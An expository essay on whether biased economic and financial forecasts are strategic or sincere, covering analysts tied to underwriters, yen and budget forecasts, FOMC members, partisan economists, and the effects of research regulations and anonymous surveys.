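A bank may win a company's business because its analyst already likes the company. Suppose analysts at five banks sincerely value a company's shares at $16, $17, $18, $19 and $20, and the company hires the bank with the $20 estimate as its underwriter. If the shares then trade at $18, that bank's analyst will honestly call them a bargain, and buyers who follow that advice will probably be disappointed.

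This selection explanation accounts for several findings. Underwriters' analysts would give higher ratings than other analysts, and their clients' stocks would do worse. The same bank would rate other banks' clients less favorably than its own, as 12 of the 14 banks in Michaely and Womack's study did. The habit of recommending stocks that had fallen also fits, because an analyst who thinks a share is worth $20 will like it better at $14 than at $18. Michaely and Womack add a psychological version, in which analysts resemble parents who think their own children are special.

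Lin and McNichols compared recommendations from lead underwriters' analysts with those from other analysts, on a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). Lead underwriters' analysts were already about 0.2 points more favourable three years before a share sale. The gap grew to about 0.5 points in the year before the sale and the six months after it, then shrank back to about 0.2 in the second year after it. This timing does not show whether companies choose a bank when its analyst is most enthusiastic or analysts flatter companies most when fees are at stake.

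Analysts' choices about which stocks to cover can also make the consensus too high, even when every published forecast is sincere. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*, found that analysts tend to take up stocks they like and drop those they dislike. Suppose ten analysts' honest forecasts run from $1.60 to $2.50 in steps of 10 cents. Their average is $2.05, but if the three analysts with the lowest forecasts don't publish, the published average is $2.20.

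Selective coverage may inflate analysts' forecasts in general, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. An underwriter's analyst can't easily drop a client, which expects continued coverage, while other analysts are free to leave. That should make the unaffiliated analysts who remain look more favourable, and so narrow the gap. Lin and McNichols's records for the year after a share sale also show little sign of analysts abandoning stocks they had rated badly. Coverage stopped after 18 percent of strong buy ratings, 17 percent of holds and 13 percent of sells and strong sells. (Analysts who left before publishing a bad rating would not show up as sellers, of course.)

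The contrast between recommendations and forecasts is harder to explain by sincere enthusiasm. If companies hired the banks that valued them most highly, those banks' analysts should have expected higher profits at some point. The only sign of this in Lin and McNichols's American data is the small difference in growth forecasts, which compounds to profits about 2 percent higher after five years. That seems too little to explain why underwriters' analysts rated 80 percent of companies a buy, while other analysts gave that rating to only 61 percent.

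Investors' reaction to hold ratings also suggests that the optimism was strategic, though less clearly. In Lin and McNichols's sample, investors marked stocks down heavily when underwriters' analysts rated them "hold", but did not discount those analysts' "buy" ratings. Sincere over-enthusiasm could explain the first reaction, because a hold rating from an analyst who usually favours a company is bad news. But if investors had thought these analysts were too enthusiastic, they should have discounted the buy ratings too. Lin and McNichols conclude that the analysts were avoiding the word "sell" to keep clients happy.

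In a later study, *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships*, O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005) found that affiliated analysts were slower than others to downgrade a stock from buy or hold, and faster to upgrade one from hold. Selection can explain why a bank's analyst started out more optimistic than others, but it gives no obvious reason for the analyst to respond faster to good news than to bad. A lasting attachment to the client might explain that difference.

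Michaely and Womack could not separate the explanations using returns alone, so they described their results to 31 finance professionals and asked whether selection or conflict of interest explained them better. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose conflict of interest, including all 13 investment managers and 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The respondents were guessing about other people's motives and may have been influenced by the press, but the bankers had little reason to think badly of their own profession.

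## Forecasters with a stake in the outcome or the decision

A bank's analyst gains when clients act on a favourable forecast. Other forecasters gain from the event itself, as an exporter does when its home currency falls or a finance minister does when the economy grows. That kind of stake gives them a reason to misreport only if the forecast changes what people do. If the yen rises, a Japanese exporter gains nothing from having told a survey that it would fall. But the stake may still bias what the exporter believes, so a forecast that favours the forecaster's interests can be either strategic or sincere wishful thinking.

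### Exporters, importers and the yen

Ito (1990), in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations*, found that Japanese companies' forecasts of the yen leaned toward exchange rates that would help their own business. Twice a month, the Japan Center for International Finance telephoned foreign exchange experts at 44 companies and asked them to forecast the yen-dollar rate one, three and six months ahead. The working-paper version, Ito (1988), covers 51 surveys between May 1985 and June 1987, all of which every company answered.

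Ito measured each company's lean by subtracting the average forecast from the company's own and averaging the difference over all the surveys. Subtracting the average removes the effect of news that every company interprets in the same way. About half of the companies had a statistically significant lean.

| | Average rise in the yen over one month |
|---|---|
| Forecast by exporters | 0.8% |
| Forecast by all companies | 1.4% |
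| Forecast by importers | 1.9% |
| Forecast by trading companies | 2.0% |
| Actual | 2.1% |

Exporters, who profit from a weak yen, forecast a weaker yen than other forecasters did at all three horizons. Trading companies, which imported more than they exported, forecast a stronger yen at all three, while importers did so significantly only at one month. The forecasts of exporters and trading companies differed from the rest by a roughly constant amount, but responded to recent exchange rate movements in the same way. Deliberately partisan forecasting would produce such a constant difference, but wishful thinking could too. The importers' bias made their forecasts more accurate, because the yen was rising faster than almost anyone expected.

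Ito doubts that exporters were using their forecasts to weaken the yen. The Center released the survey average to the press, and an average that predicted a weaker yen could have prompted traders to sell. But to shift an average of 44 forecasts by half a yen, one company would have had to misstate its own by 22 yen, which the Center would have noticed. Nine exporters acting together could have produced the same shift by changing their forecasts by about 2.4 yen each, but the list of respondents was secret. Traders who suspected manipulation would also have stopped paying attention to the survey.

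Alternatively, respondents may have given their company's in-house exchange rate as their forecast. Japanese manufacturers and trading companies set such a rate for internal accounts, and they may have chosen a favorable one to encourage the sales department. The bias would then be deliberate, but intended to influence the company's own staff.

Unequal costs of error are a poor explanation, because an exporter that feared a sudden rise in the yen would plan for a stronger yen than it expected, not a weaker one. Wishful thinking seems the most likely cause, and Ito suggests that the companies may have been naive.

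Ashiya looked for the same pattern in Japanese growth forecasts and did not find it. Banks, securities firms, trading companies and insurers all do more business when the economy is strong, so wishful thinking should make them more optimistic than research institutes. But research institutes were more optimistic, as mentioned earlier, and banks' year-ahead forecasts were significantly more pessimistic than other institutions'. This is only limited evidence against wishful thinking, because nearly everyone likes growth, whereas a weaker yen helps some companies and hurts others. Wishful thinking could therefore raise all the growth forecasts without creating any difference between industries.

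### Governments that forecast away their deficits

A finance ministry has a more direct reason to mislead, because its forecast feeds into a decision it cares about. If the ministry expects tax revenue to grow, it can put off cutting spending or raising taxes. Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic by these amounts:

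| Years ahead | Growth rate (percentage points) | Budget balance (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

American and British budget forecasts made three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3 percent of GDP, which was about the size of the deficits those governments ran. On average, each government was therefore predicting that its deficit would disappear within three years. In 2001, the White House forecast surpluses totaling nearly $5 trillion over the next decade, which helped persuade Congress to approve tax cuts and spending increases. The ten-year forecast soon changed to a $5 trillion deficit.

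Frankel used the euro area's budget rule to test whether incentives make this optimism worse. The Stability and Growth Pact limits a member's deficit to 3 percent of GDP, so an optimistic forecast lets a government claim that it will comply without changing its policies. Frankel calls this "planning to cheat", a phrase borrowed from Beetsma, Giuliodori and Wierts. For every percent that output stood above its long-run trend, the optimistic bias in euro members' three-year budget forecasts grew by about 0.5 percent of GDP, compared with about 0.3 percent for all the countries together. In *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, Frankel adds that most euro countries with deficits over the limit kept forecasting future deficits below it every year until the crisis of 2010.

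In the five years before joining the euro, by contrast, countries made growth forecasts that were too high but budget forecasts that showed no such bias. Frankel's explanation is that existing members could still refuse to admit them, so they had to achieve good budget figures, not just forecast them. The threat of a fine after entry was much less credible, so this is fairly good evidence that countries responded to incentives.

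Several facts make the general optimism look less strategic. Britain's three-year forecasts were among the most optimistic, although it never joined the euro. Budget plans are also partly targets, and an official who expects ministries to overspend may publish an ambitious figure to restrain them. Many of the three-year records cover only 2001 to 2009, so they include a financial crash that honest forecasters also missed. The crash may also exaggerate the link between optimism and booms, because the weak years after it lower the long-run trend and make the years before it look more like a boom than they did at the time.

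Private forecasters provide a better benchmark because they faced the same surprises. Frankel cites Ashiya's finding that Japanese official growth forecasts made 16 months ahead were 0.7 percentage points too high and significantly less accurate than private ones.

Frankel recommends taking the forecasts away from politicians, as Chile did with budget institutions it created in 2000. Chile's one-year growth forecasts were too low by 0.8 percentage points on average. But official budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were also too pessimistic. All four countries export commodities, so unexpectedly high commodity prices may partly explain the results that Frankel credits to Chile's institutions.

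### Committee members without a vote

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. The Federal Reserve's governors and the president of the New York Fed always vote, while the presidents of the other eleven regional banks take turns, four at a time. All of them submit forecasts. A president without a vote may still want to influence the decision, and can do so by forecasting higher or lower inflation than they actually expect.

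Tillmann (2011), in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, found that non-voters who favoured tighter policy forecast higher inflation than the consensus, and those who favoured looser policy forecast lower inflation. Because voting rights rotate automatically, Federal Reserve Bank presidents cannot choose to give up their vote in years when they hold unusual views, so comparing voters with non-voters is more informative than comparing people who chose different jobs.

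Rülke and Tillmann (2010), in *Do FOMC Members Herd?*, tested members' forecasts from 1992 to 1998 for exaggeration. They counted how often forecasts above the consensus proved too high and forecasts below it proved too low. Honest forecasts should miss in those directions about half the time. Inflation forecasts did so 64 percent of the time among non-voting members and 57 percent among voting members. Neither group clearly exaggerated its forecasts of growth or unemployment.

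The gap between 64 and 57 percent could easily be chance. Rülke and Tillmann count 214 non-voter forecasts, but with seven non-voting presidents at a time and three forecasts a year, seven years can yield at most 147. Their numbers would fit a comparison between all the regional presidents and the governors, in which case many of the supposed non-voters had votes. Nakazono (2013) does find that governors stay close to the committee's previous consensus while presidents move away from it.

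In *Regional, individual and political determinants of FOMC members' key macroeconomic forecasts*, Eichler and Lähner compared presidents with one another and found a regional bias in their forecasts, which was stronger among those without a vote. Presidents may sincerely give too much weight to their local economies, but that would not obviously explain why the bias differed between voters and nonvoters.

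The strongest challenge to Tillmann comes from *Appropriate monetary policy and forecast disagreement at the FOMC* (Schultefrankenfeld, 2017), which matched members' votes with their forecasts from 1992 to 2005. Members who voted for higher interest rates than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment. But they submitted their final forecasts after the vote, so a member who had just been outvoted may have honestly expected the lower rate to push inflation up.

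This defence depends on what the members thought they were forecasting. The Fed asks each member to assume whatever policy they consider appropriate. A member who wanted higher rates and followed that instruction would assume higher rates, which should hold inflation down. Schultefrankenfeld assumes instead that members forecast what would happen under the rate the committee had chosen.

Schultefrankenfeld also looked at members who switched between voting with the majority and dissenting. When their preferred interest rate rose, they revised their forecasts less than other members did. Someone who used forecasts to advertise a new disagreement would probably revise them more, so this is evidence against exaggeration by voters. It is only weak evidence about non-voters, because the analysis covers only members who had voted at least once in the previous half-year.

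Members' forecasts may also differ because their sincere beliefs differ. Policymakers have long disagreed about how far interest rates affect inflation and how far they affect jobs and output, according to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, found that the inflation members had lived through helped predict their votes, the tone of their speeches and the differences between their inflation forecasts. Someone who remembers high inflation may sincerely expect more of it and so want higher rates. Such memories can explain why advocates of higher rates forecast more inflation, but they stay the same when a president gains or loses a vote, so the case for strategy rests on the differences between voters and non-voters.

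### Republican and Democratic economists

Political loyalty can also make a sincere forecast look like advocacy. Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, matched economists in the *Wall Street Journal* survey with records of political donations, voter registration and partisan jobs. The survey data cover nearly 40 years and more than 300 economists, according to an article by Lakdawala. When a Republican was president, economists linked to the Republicans forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than those linked to the Democrats. Republicans' forecasts were also less accurate under Republican presidents.

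Kay and colleagues think these economists believed their forecasts, rather than slanting them to support their party, even though the *Journal* prints their names. The bias appeared only in forecasts of growth, not in those of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. It also grew when tax cuts were prominent in public debate, and the two parties sincerely disagree about how tax cuts affect growth.

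Their explanation is that economists combine economic data with political beliefs, and rely more on those beliefs where the data are poor. Suppose that before seeing any data, Republicans expect growth to be 0.7 points higher than Democrats do. If the data are exactly as precise as those initial beliefs, honest forecasts will differ by 0.35 points. If the data are nine times as precise, the difference falls to 0.07 points, which would be hard to detect. The same political disagreement could therefore be detectable only in growth forecasts.

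This does not rule out advocacy, because growth is also a figure presidents like to boast about. But a forecaster trying to help a president would have reason to predict low unemployment too, and sincere belief better explains the lack of bias in unemployment forecasts.

A similar bias affects stock analysts. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* reports that the same analyst, in the same year, was more pessimistic about companies whose chief executives supported the other party. The previous chief executive's politics made no significant difference. This bias seems unlikely to be tactical, since analysts depend on managers for information and gain little by being pessimistic about the companies of those who support the other party.

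### When a warning changes the outcome

Forecasts that influence policy can change the events they predict. If a central bank's staff warn of high inflation and the bank raises interest rates, inflation may stay low. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern speculated that such feedback would invalidate any public forecast. Later economists showed that a forecaster who can anticipate the reaction can allow for it. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) examines the case where the forecaster is unsure how strongly the policymaker will react.

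In their model, the forecaster knows what inflation would be if the policymaker did nothing. The policymaker infers that rate from the forecast and then closes some fraction of the gap between it and the target. The forecaster does not know the fraction in advance and wants only to minimize the expected squared error.

Suppose the target is 2 percent, inflation would reach 6 percent without action, and the central bank is equally likely to close 10 percent or 90 percent of the gap. Inflation will then be 5.6 or 2.4 percent, which averages 4.0, so 4.0 looks like the honest forecast. But the bank already knows the forecaster's rule, which in this case is to publish 1.4 plus 0.3 times the rate that inflation would reach without action. It would read a forecast of 4.0 as a warning of 8.7 percent inflation and react too strongly. Leaving chance events aside, the two forecasts compare as follows:

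| Published forecast | Inflation the bank thinks is coming | Outcome if it closes 10% of the gap | Outcome if it closes 90% | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 4.0 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 8.9 |

The forecaster does best by publishing an inflation forecast of 3.2 percent while expecting 4.0 percent. If prices were heading for a fall of 2 percent, the forecaster would do best by publishing 0.8 percent while expecting zero. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy therefore understates inflation when it is heading high and overstates it when it is heading low.

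Economists often check forecasts by measuring how much the outcome rises, on average, for each extra point of forecast. It should rise by one point. Here it rises by 1.67, because average outcomes go from 0 to 4.0 as forecasts go from 0.8 to 3.2. An economist who ignored the feedback could easily mistake this for herding, because forecasters who shade toward public information to protect their reputations produce the same pattern. If the bank closed the whole gap on average, inflation would average 2 percent whatever the forecast, and the forecasts would look worthless even though the bank needed them to hit its target.

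The bias disappears if the forecaster knows exactly how the bank will respond. If the bank always closed half the gap, inflation would average 4.0 percent, and the forecaster would publish 4.0.

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare the model with inflation forecasts by the Fed's own staff. Between 1980 and 2019, these forecasts were biased for long periods, but the direction of the bias changed. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, an extra percentage point of forecast inflation was associated with roughly an extra point of actual inflation, but by the mid-2000s it was associated with lower inflation. Other researchers had interpreted the later results as a breakdown of rationality. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu show that feedback could also produce them, but don't claim it is the only cause. The staff also base their forecasts on an assumed path for interest rates, so some of their errors may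 reflect the committee's decision to set a different path.

Strategic bias can also be hard to detect when a forecast affects the outcome. Suppose an influential exporter privately expects a rate of 150 yen to the dollar but publishes 155, and traders who believe the forecast sell yen until the rate reaches 155. The forecast has zero error, so checking its accuracy wouldn't reveal the bias. Or suppose two economists each warn of 4 percent inflation, the central bank raises rates, and inflation comes in at 2 percent. One believed the warning, while the other privately expected 3 percent and exaggerated to get higher rates. Their forecast records are identical, and both can say that the warning worked.

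A forecaster can make a warning clearer by stating what will happen if policy stays the same. The outcome then tests the forecast directly only if policy does stay the same. If people act on the warning, whether it is about inflation or AI, the forecast may never be tested directly, so exaggeration meant to change policy is hardest to detect when it succeeds.

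## What happened when rules or competition changed

Comparing analysts with and without banking ties cannot show whether the fees made analysts optimistic or whether banks won the fees because their analysts were already optimistic. Economists therefore look for events that change the reward for optimism but leave the companies much as they were. A new rule on bonuses, for example, gives analysts no reason to think less of a company they sincerely like.

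A plain before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because share prices and profits change in the meantime too. Researchers deal with this by adding a control group, which lived through the same years but escaped the event:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the control group)

Suppose forecasts for the affected companies were too high by 2.70 percent of the share price before the event and by 2.95 percent after it. For similar unaffected companies, the excess rose from 2.70 to 2.82 percent. The excess grew by 0.25 percentage points in the first group and 0.12 in the second, so the estimated effect of the event is 0.13 percentage points. The method assumes that without the event, the excess would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

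### When brokerages merged

If two brokerages that follow the same company merge, they usually need only one of their two analysts. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, used 15 such mergers between 1984 and 2005, which affected 948 stocks. They compared each stock with others of similar size, valuation, recent returns and number of analysts. The affected stocks lost about one analyst on average, and the remaining forecasts became more optimistic:

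| Analysts covering the stock before the merger | Rise in average optimism (percent of share price) | On a $50 share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 0.78 | 39 cents |
| 6 to 20 | 0.17 | 9 cents |
| More than 20 | 0.03* | 2 cents |
| All stocks | 0.13 | 7 cents |

*Not statistically significant.

The overall rise is small compared with the typical forecast error for these stocks, an overestimate of about $1.40 on a $50 share. It is also only marginally significant, although average optimism rose after 12 of the 15 mergers.

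Hong and Kacperczyk attribute the rise to lost competition. They found no sign that merged firms had fired the more pessimistic analyst, and analysts at other brokerages also became more optimistic, by 0.11 percent of the share price. The companies' actual profits did not change relative to the control group, so the forecasts must have risen. Optimism did not rise for stocks that only one of the merging brokerages had covered, which makes it unlikely that these brokerages just happened to favour companies that were about to disappoint.

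Hong and Kacperczyk's main explanation is that one independent analyst can force the others to admit bad news. In an invented example, each analyst has a 20 percent chance of being someone a company cannot influence. With five analysts, the chance that at least one is independent is 67 percent, and losing an analyst cuts it to 59 percent. With 21 analysts, the chance is about 99 percent, and losing one barely changes it. Hong and Kacperczyk point to Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst, who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. Analysts at other brokerages then reported the same bad news.

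This is good evidence that competition reduces bias, but weaker evidence that the bias was strategic. Sincere optimists may also become more biased when a gloomier colleague leaves, because nobody is left to persuade them that they are wrong. Hong and Kacperczyk's career data support the strategic explanation. Optimistic analysts were more likely to move to a larger brokerage, but this advantage shrank as more analysts covered their stocks, and they estimate that it vanished at about 24 analysts. Companies with few analysts apparently had more to gain from influencing them.

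Simply comparing heavily and lightly covered stocks gives an effect of at most 0.02 percent of the share price for each analyst lost, about a sixth of the merger estimate. Analysts tend to follow companies they like, so a heavily covered stock has many enthusiastic analysts, and their enthusiasm hides the effect of competition.

### Separating research from banking

American regulators targeted the conflict of interest directly. In July 2002, new rules from the securities industry's self-regulators took effect at almost every brokerage. They barred investment bankers from supervising analysts and required research reports to explain the firm's ratings and disclose what percentage were buys, holds and sells. That December, regulators announced a legal settlement that set stricter terms for ten large investment banks. It was completed in 2003, and two more banks joined in 2004. The banks paid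 more than $1.4 billion, separated research staff from banking staff, and stopped using banking revenue to set analysts' pay. Another rule from 2003 requires analysts to certify that their reports reflect their personal views.

Brokerages' ratings became much less optimistic. The Government Accountability Office's *Securities Research* (2012) reviewed ten studies of the reforms. One, by Brad Barber and colleagues, found that brokerages had at one point issued 35 buy ratings for every sell rating, but that by June 2003 the ratio was 3 to 1.

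The rules don't explain all of the decline in the share of buy ratings, which began in mid-2000, two years before they took effect. Technology stocks were collapsing, and honest analysts would have downgraded companies anyway. But after the rules took effect, buy ratings fell faster at the banks in the settlement than elsewhere, and a falling market does not obviously explain that difference.

Some of the change was in what the ratings meant. *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) found that eight of the ten original settlement banks adopted new rating systems around this time. After that, investors no longer treated a hold from these banks as a sell, and share prices fell only after an explicit sell rating. Investors still seemed to treat a hold from other brokerages as a sell.

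The gap between affiliated and other analysts is a better test of strategic bias than the share of buy ratings. According to Madureira, an underwriting relationship raised the odds of a favourable rating by 50 percent before the rules. If other brokerages rated 60 percent of such stocks favourably, the underwriter would have rated about 69 percent favourably. The difference largely disappeared after the rules. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, likewise found that affiliation no longer made a favourable rating more likely, but affiliated analysts were still reluctant to issue unfavourable ones.

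### Rules for everyone, penalties for twelve

Several reforms came within about a year, so it is hard to tell which one worked. Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, summarises a study with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller that partly separates their effects. The industry's new rules applied to all large banks, but only 12 had to sign the settlement. If the general rules were enough, affiliation bias should have shrunk both at those 12 banks and at the others.

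The study covered 1998 to 2009 and compared each rating with the median rating for the same stock, so a general fall in the market should have affected both about equally. It also counted more kinds of banking business than most earlier work, including bond sales and advice on mergers. At the 12 banks, affiliation bias fell by up to 81 percent after the settlement and was gone by 2009. It stayed strong at the other banks, a pattern that may not have shown up in studies that pooled all brokerages or looked only at share sales.

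These results are hard to explain by honest enthusiasm alone. Companies could still read analysts' ratings and hire the bank that liked them best, so this selection should have preserved the bias at the 12 banks too. The settlement may have weakened selection a little by banning analysts from sales pitches, where a company could have judged their enthusiasm. But the simplest explanation is that biased ratings had become riskier for these banks.

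The bias that remained at the 12 banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement. New recruits showed none, whereas at the other banks both longer-serving analysts and new recruits were biased. Larocque and colleagues suggest that the settlement banks changed their culture, hiring or training. The remaining bias slightly complicates the strategic explanation. If the longer-serving analysts had been consciously inflating their ratings for a bonus, they should have stopped once the bonus was gone, unless they feared losing access to managers or had come to believe their own reports.

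The 12 banks were also mostly the biggest and best-known firms, and they had just been through a public scandal. Comparing them with the other firms therefore can't show how much of any difference came from moving analysts away from bankers and how much came from fines, embarrassment and the fear of being caught again.

### Less bias, but not more information

Kadan and colleagues found that favourable ratings became more informative after the rules changed, measured by how investors responded. Unfavourable and neutral ratings became less informative, as did ratings as a whole. These results only partly fit the expectation that ratings become more informative when analysts stop hiding what they think.

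Part of this follows from the new mix of ratings. When nearly every stock is rated a buy, another buy gives investors little information, while a hold is a serious warning. As holds become common, buys become more informative and holds less so. University of Michigan News, in *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*, reports a similar pattern across 463 brokerages. Buy recommendations from the brokerages that issued them least often beat those from the brokerages that issued them most often by about half a percentage point a month. Downgrades from the most optimistic brokerages were more profitable to follow than downgrades from the gloomiest, by nearly as much. The rule that made firms publish their percentages of buys, holds and sells therefore helped investors work out how informative a particular firm's "buy" was.

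The new mix does not explain why ratings became less informative overall. One possible reason is that many brokerages replaced five grades with three, so readers could no longer tell a strong buy from a mild one. Analysts may also have known less, because Regulation Fair Disclosure, a separate rule in force since October 2000, stopped companies from giving important news to favoured analysts before telling the public. Some of the best analysts also left the settlement banks, so those banks may have lost skill as well as bias. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* examines these departures.

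Other evidence on whether research improved is mixed. In *NASD Rule 2711 and Changes in Analysts' Independence in Making Stock Recommendations*, Chen and Chen (2009) calculated each stock's value from analysts' own earnings forecasts. After the rules, ratings followed those values more closely and banking conflicts less closely. This suggests that fewer analysts were rating a stock highly while forecasting its earnings cautiously. But one study in GAO's review found that investment banks' earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other firms.

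Hovakimian and Saenyasiri (2010), in *Conflicts of Interest and Analysts Behavior*, found that earnings forecasts had been too high on average before the settlement and that this bias then declined. They treat Regulation Fair Disclosure as a second possible cause, since analysts have less reason to flatter managers who can no longer reward them with private news. The 2001 recession may also explain part of the decline, since it would have made even honest forecasts from before the settlement look too high.

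### Ending the settlement

In December 2025, the SEC agreed to end what remained of the settlement, subject to court approval (Simpson Thacher, *SEC Agrees to Terminate Remaining Undertakings Under the Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). Several of the banks had asked for release, arguing that they no longer needed the special restrictions, which included a firewall on communication between analysts and bankers (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks*, 2025). Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, supported the decision, and in *Time to Move On* he points to changes in the general rules for stock research since the settlement.

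Larocque's results give some reason to worry that bias could return at the 12 banks, because the general rules of 2002 and 2003 left strong bias at banks outside the settlement. But those data end in 2009 and may be of little use for judging the current rules. The 12 banks' analysts may also stay unbiased without special restrictions if the banks' cultural change has lasted. If affiliation bias returned at those banks alone, that would be strong evidence that it is strategic, because it would have fallen when the penalties increased and risen again when they eased.

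### Making investors pay for research

Until 2018, fund managers usually paid for research through the commissions on their trades. That year, European Union financial rules known as MiFID II made them pay for research separately, which gave analysts more reason to produce work that clients would buy for its own sake.

Most of the research finds that fewer analysts covered European companies after MiFID II. Writing in IR Magazine, Yifeng Guo and Lira Mota compared European and American companies from 2014 to 2018 and found that European coverage fell by 7.67 percent. Lang, Pinto and Sul's *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research* (2019) also found a fall relative to American companies, largest for big, established companies that already had many analysts. *The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* reports instead that the losses were mainly at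 companies that mattered less to brokerages. *MiFID II research unbundling* (2020), by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, however, reports no significant change in the number of analysts making earnings forecasts, and treats the loss of coverage at some companies as part of a longer trend.

The quality of analysts' research seems to have improved after MiFID II. *The Effects of MiFID II* reports more accurate individual forecasts and stronger market reactions to recommendations. Guo and Mota also found better forecasts, which Columbia Business School's summary of their study attributes to stronger competition among analysts.

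This looks like the opposite of what happened after the American mergers, when losing analysts made forecasts worse. The results probably differ because of who left and why. The mergers removed analysts whose jobs were duplicated and gave those who remained no new reason to be careful. MiFID II made analysts compete for clients' research budgets and tended to drive out weaker ones. Those who stopped covering European companies had, on average, made larger errors and been more optimistic.

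This is the survivorship effect again, so a more accurate or less optimistic panel after 2018 would not show that any analyst had become more careful or honest. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same analysts before and after the rule, ideally on the same companies.

The EU has since let managers combine the payments again, at first only for research on companies worth up to €1 billion. Research continued to decline, according to a text published by the Council of the EU. Under the new rules, managers can choose how to pay for research on companies of any size. The detailed provisions applied from 6 June 2026, although McCann FitzGerald, in *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling* (2026), saw no obvious sign that month that they had passed into national law. At least once a year, managers must also assess the quality and value of the research they buy, according to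 A&O Shearman's *Commission Delegated Directive on third-party execution and research services under MiFID II*.

Economists may learn less from this reversal than from the original rule. In 2018 managers had to separate the payments. Now that separation is optional, the managers who care most about good research may keep paying for it separately. If their analysts are more accurate, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is the payment method or the managers' choice of analysts.

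## Named and anonymous forecasts compared

Anonymity, like a new rule, can remove the reward for a biased forecast, because a newspaper cannot congratulate an unidentified winner and a client cannot drop an economist over an untraceable forecast. If being named gives forecasters a reason to distort their predictions, the same people should give different numbers when they answer anonymously, and the gap would be a fairly direct measure of strategic bias.

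The comparison works only if the anonymous forecast is honest, and Marinovic and colleagues warn that their theory does not predict what forecasters do in an anonymous survey. A forecaster whose reward is the same whatever she says has no particular reason to give her best estimate. A little pride in being right would be enough to make her give it, but if she is slightly lazy she may send in whatever number she already has on file.

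### What should change when the names go

In the earlier example, a forecaster has a prior of 2 percent, a signal of 4 percent and an honest forecast of 3 percent. The table shows what each motive makes her publish under her own name, and what should happen if anonymity makes her and her colleagues honest. The partisan forecaster adds 0.3 points to her honest forecast.

| Motive | Named forecast | Anonymous forecast | Her expected squared error | Dispersion across forecasters |
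|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational, audience expects honesty | 2.5 | 3.0 | falls from 0.75 to 0.50 | rises from 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Contest | 3.24 | 3.0 | falls from 0.56 to 0.50 | falls from 0.62 to 0.50 |
| Partisan | 3.3 | 3.0 | falls from 0.59 to 0.50 | stays at 0.50 |

Accuracy improves in every row, so more accurate anonymous forecasts would suggest that names do harm without showing how. Dispersion tells us more, because it should rise if the named forecasters were herding and fall if they were exaggerating. If the whole panel moves in one direction, the motive was probably partisan. (If the audience already allowed for the reputational motive, the change is harder to see. Forecasters who used to reveal only "high" or "low" would start giving exact figures, and dispersion might hardly move.)

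The partisan row is the least certain because it depends on someone rewarding the forecaster personally for optimism, as a company's managers might reward a friendly analyst. A forecaster who only wants to sway a decision should still add her 0.3 points when anonymous, because her number counts in the average as much as a named one would.

Anonymity may also make people careless, as some economists told Croushore. Suppose the forecaster does less work and her signal becomes half as precise. Her honest forecast then has an expected squared error of 0.67, which is worse than the 0.56 she had when she exaggerated to win a contest. An anonymous survey can therefore be more honest but less accurate than a named one, and someone who looked only at the errors would wrongly conclude that naming forecasters makes them more honest.

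### Lamont's test without the names

Lamont found that economists in the *Business Week* survey made bolder forecasts as they gained experience, and attributed this to the pursuit of reputation. If that is right, the pattern should be weaker or absent where nobody outside the survey knows who made which forecast. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Stark looked for this pattern in the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey, and the results contradicted Lamont's. Stark argued that the surveys' methods differ in a way that points to a broader theory, which could explain why the two economists' results were different.

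Anonymity is the obvious candidate to explain that difference. If it is the explanation, neither economist made a mistake. Experienced economists would make bolder forecasts under their own names, because they can benefit from the attention, and would have no reason to do so anonymously.

However, Mitchell and Pearce found no such rise on the *Wall Street Journal* panel, whose forecasters are named, so the lack of a rise in the Philadelphia survey need not be due to anonymity. Both panels may have included few founders of consulting firms, the group whose boldness rose most in *Business Week*.

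A better test would compare the same founders' named and anonymous forecasts. If a consultant gave *Business Week* a bold forecast and the Philadelphia Fed a cautious one in the same month, it would be hard to attribute the difference to anything except that *Business Week* publishes forecasters' names.

### More disagreement, not less

Marinovic and colleagues compared the dispersion of forecasts in the two surveys. Their estimates from *Business Week* growth forecasts for 1972 to 2004 imply that forecasters exaggerated, giving their private signals a weight of about 0.27 when the honest weight would have been about 0.13. In their model, dispersion is proportional to that weight, so honest forecasts based on the same information should have had about half the standard deviation, or about 0.42 percentage points instead of the average of 0.84.

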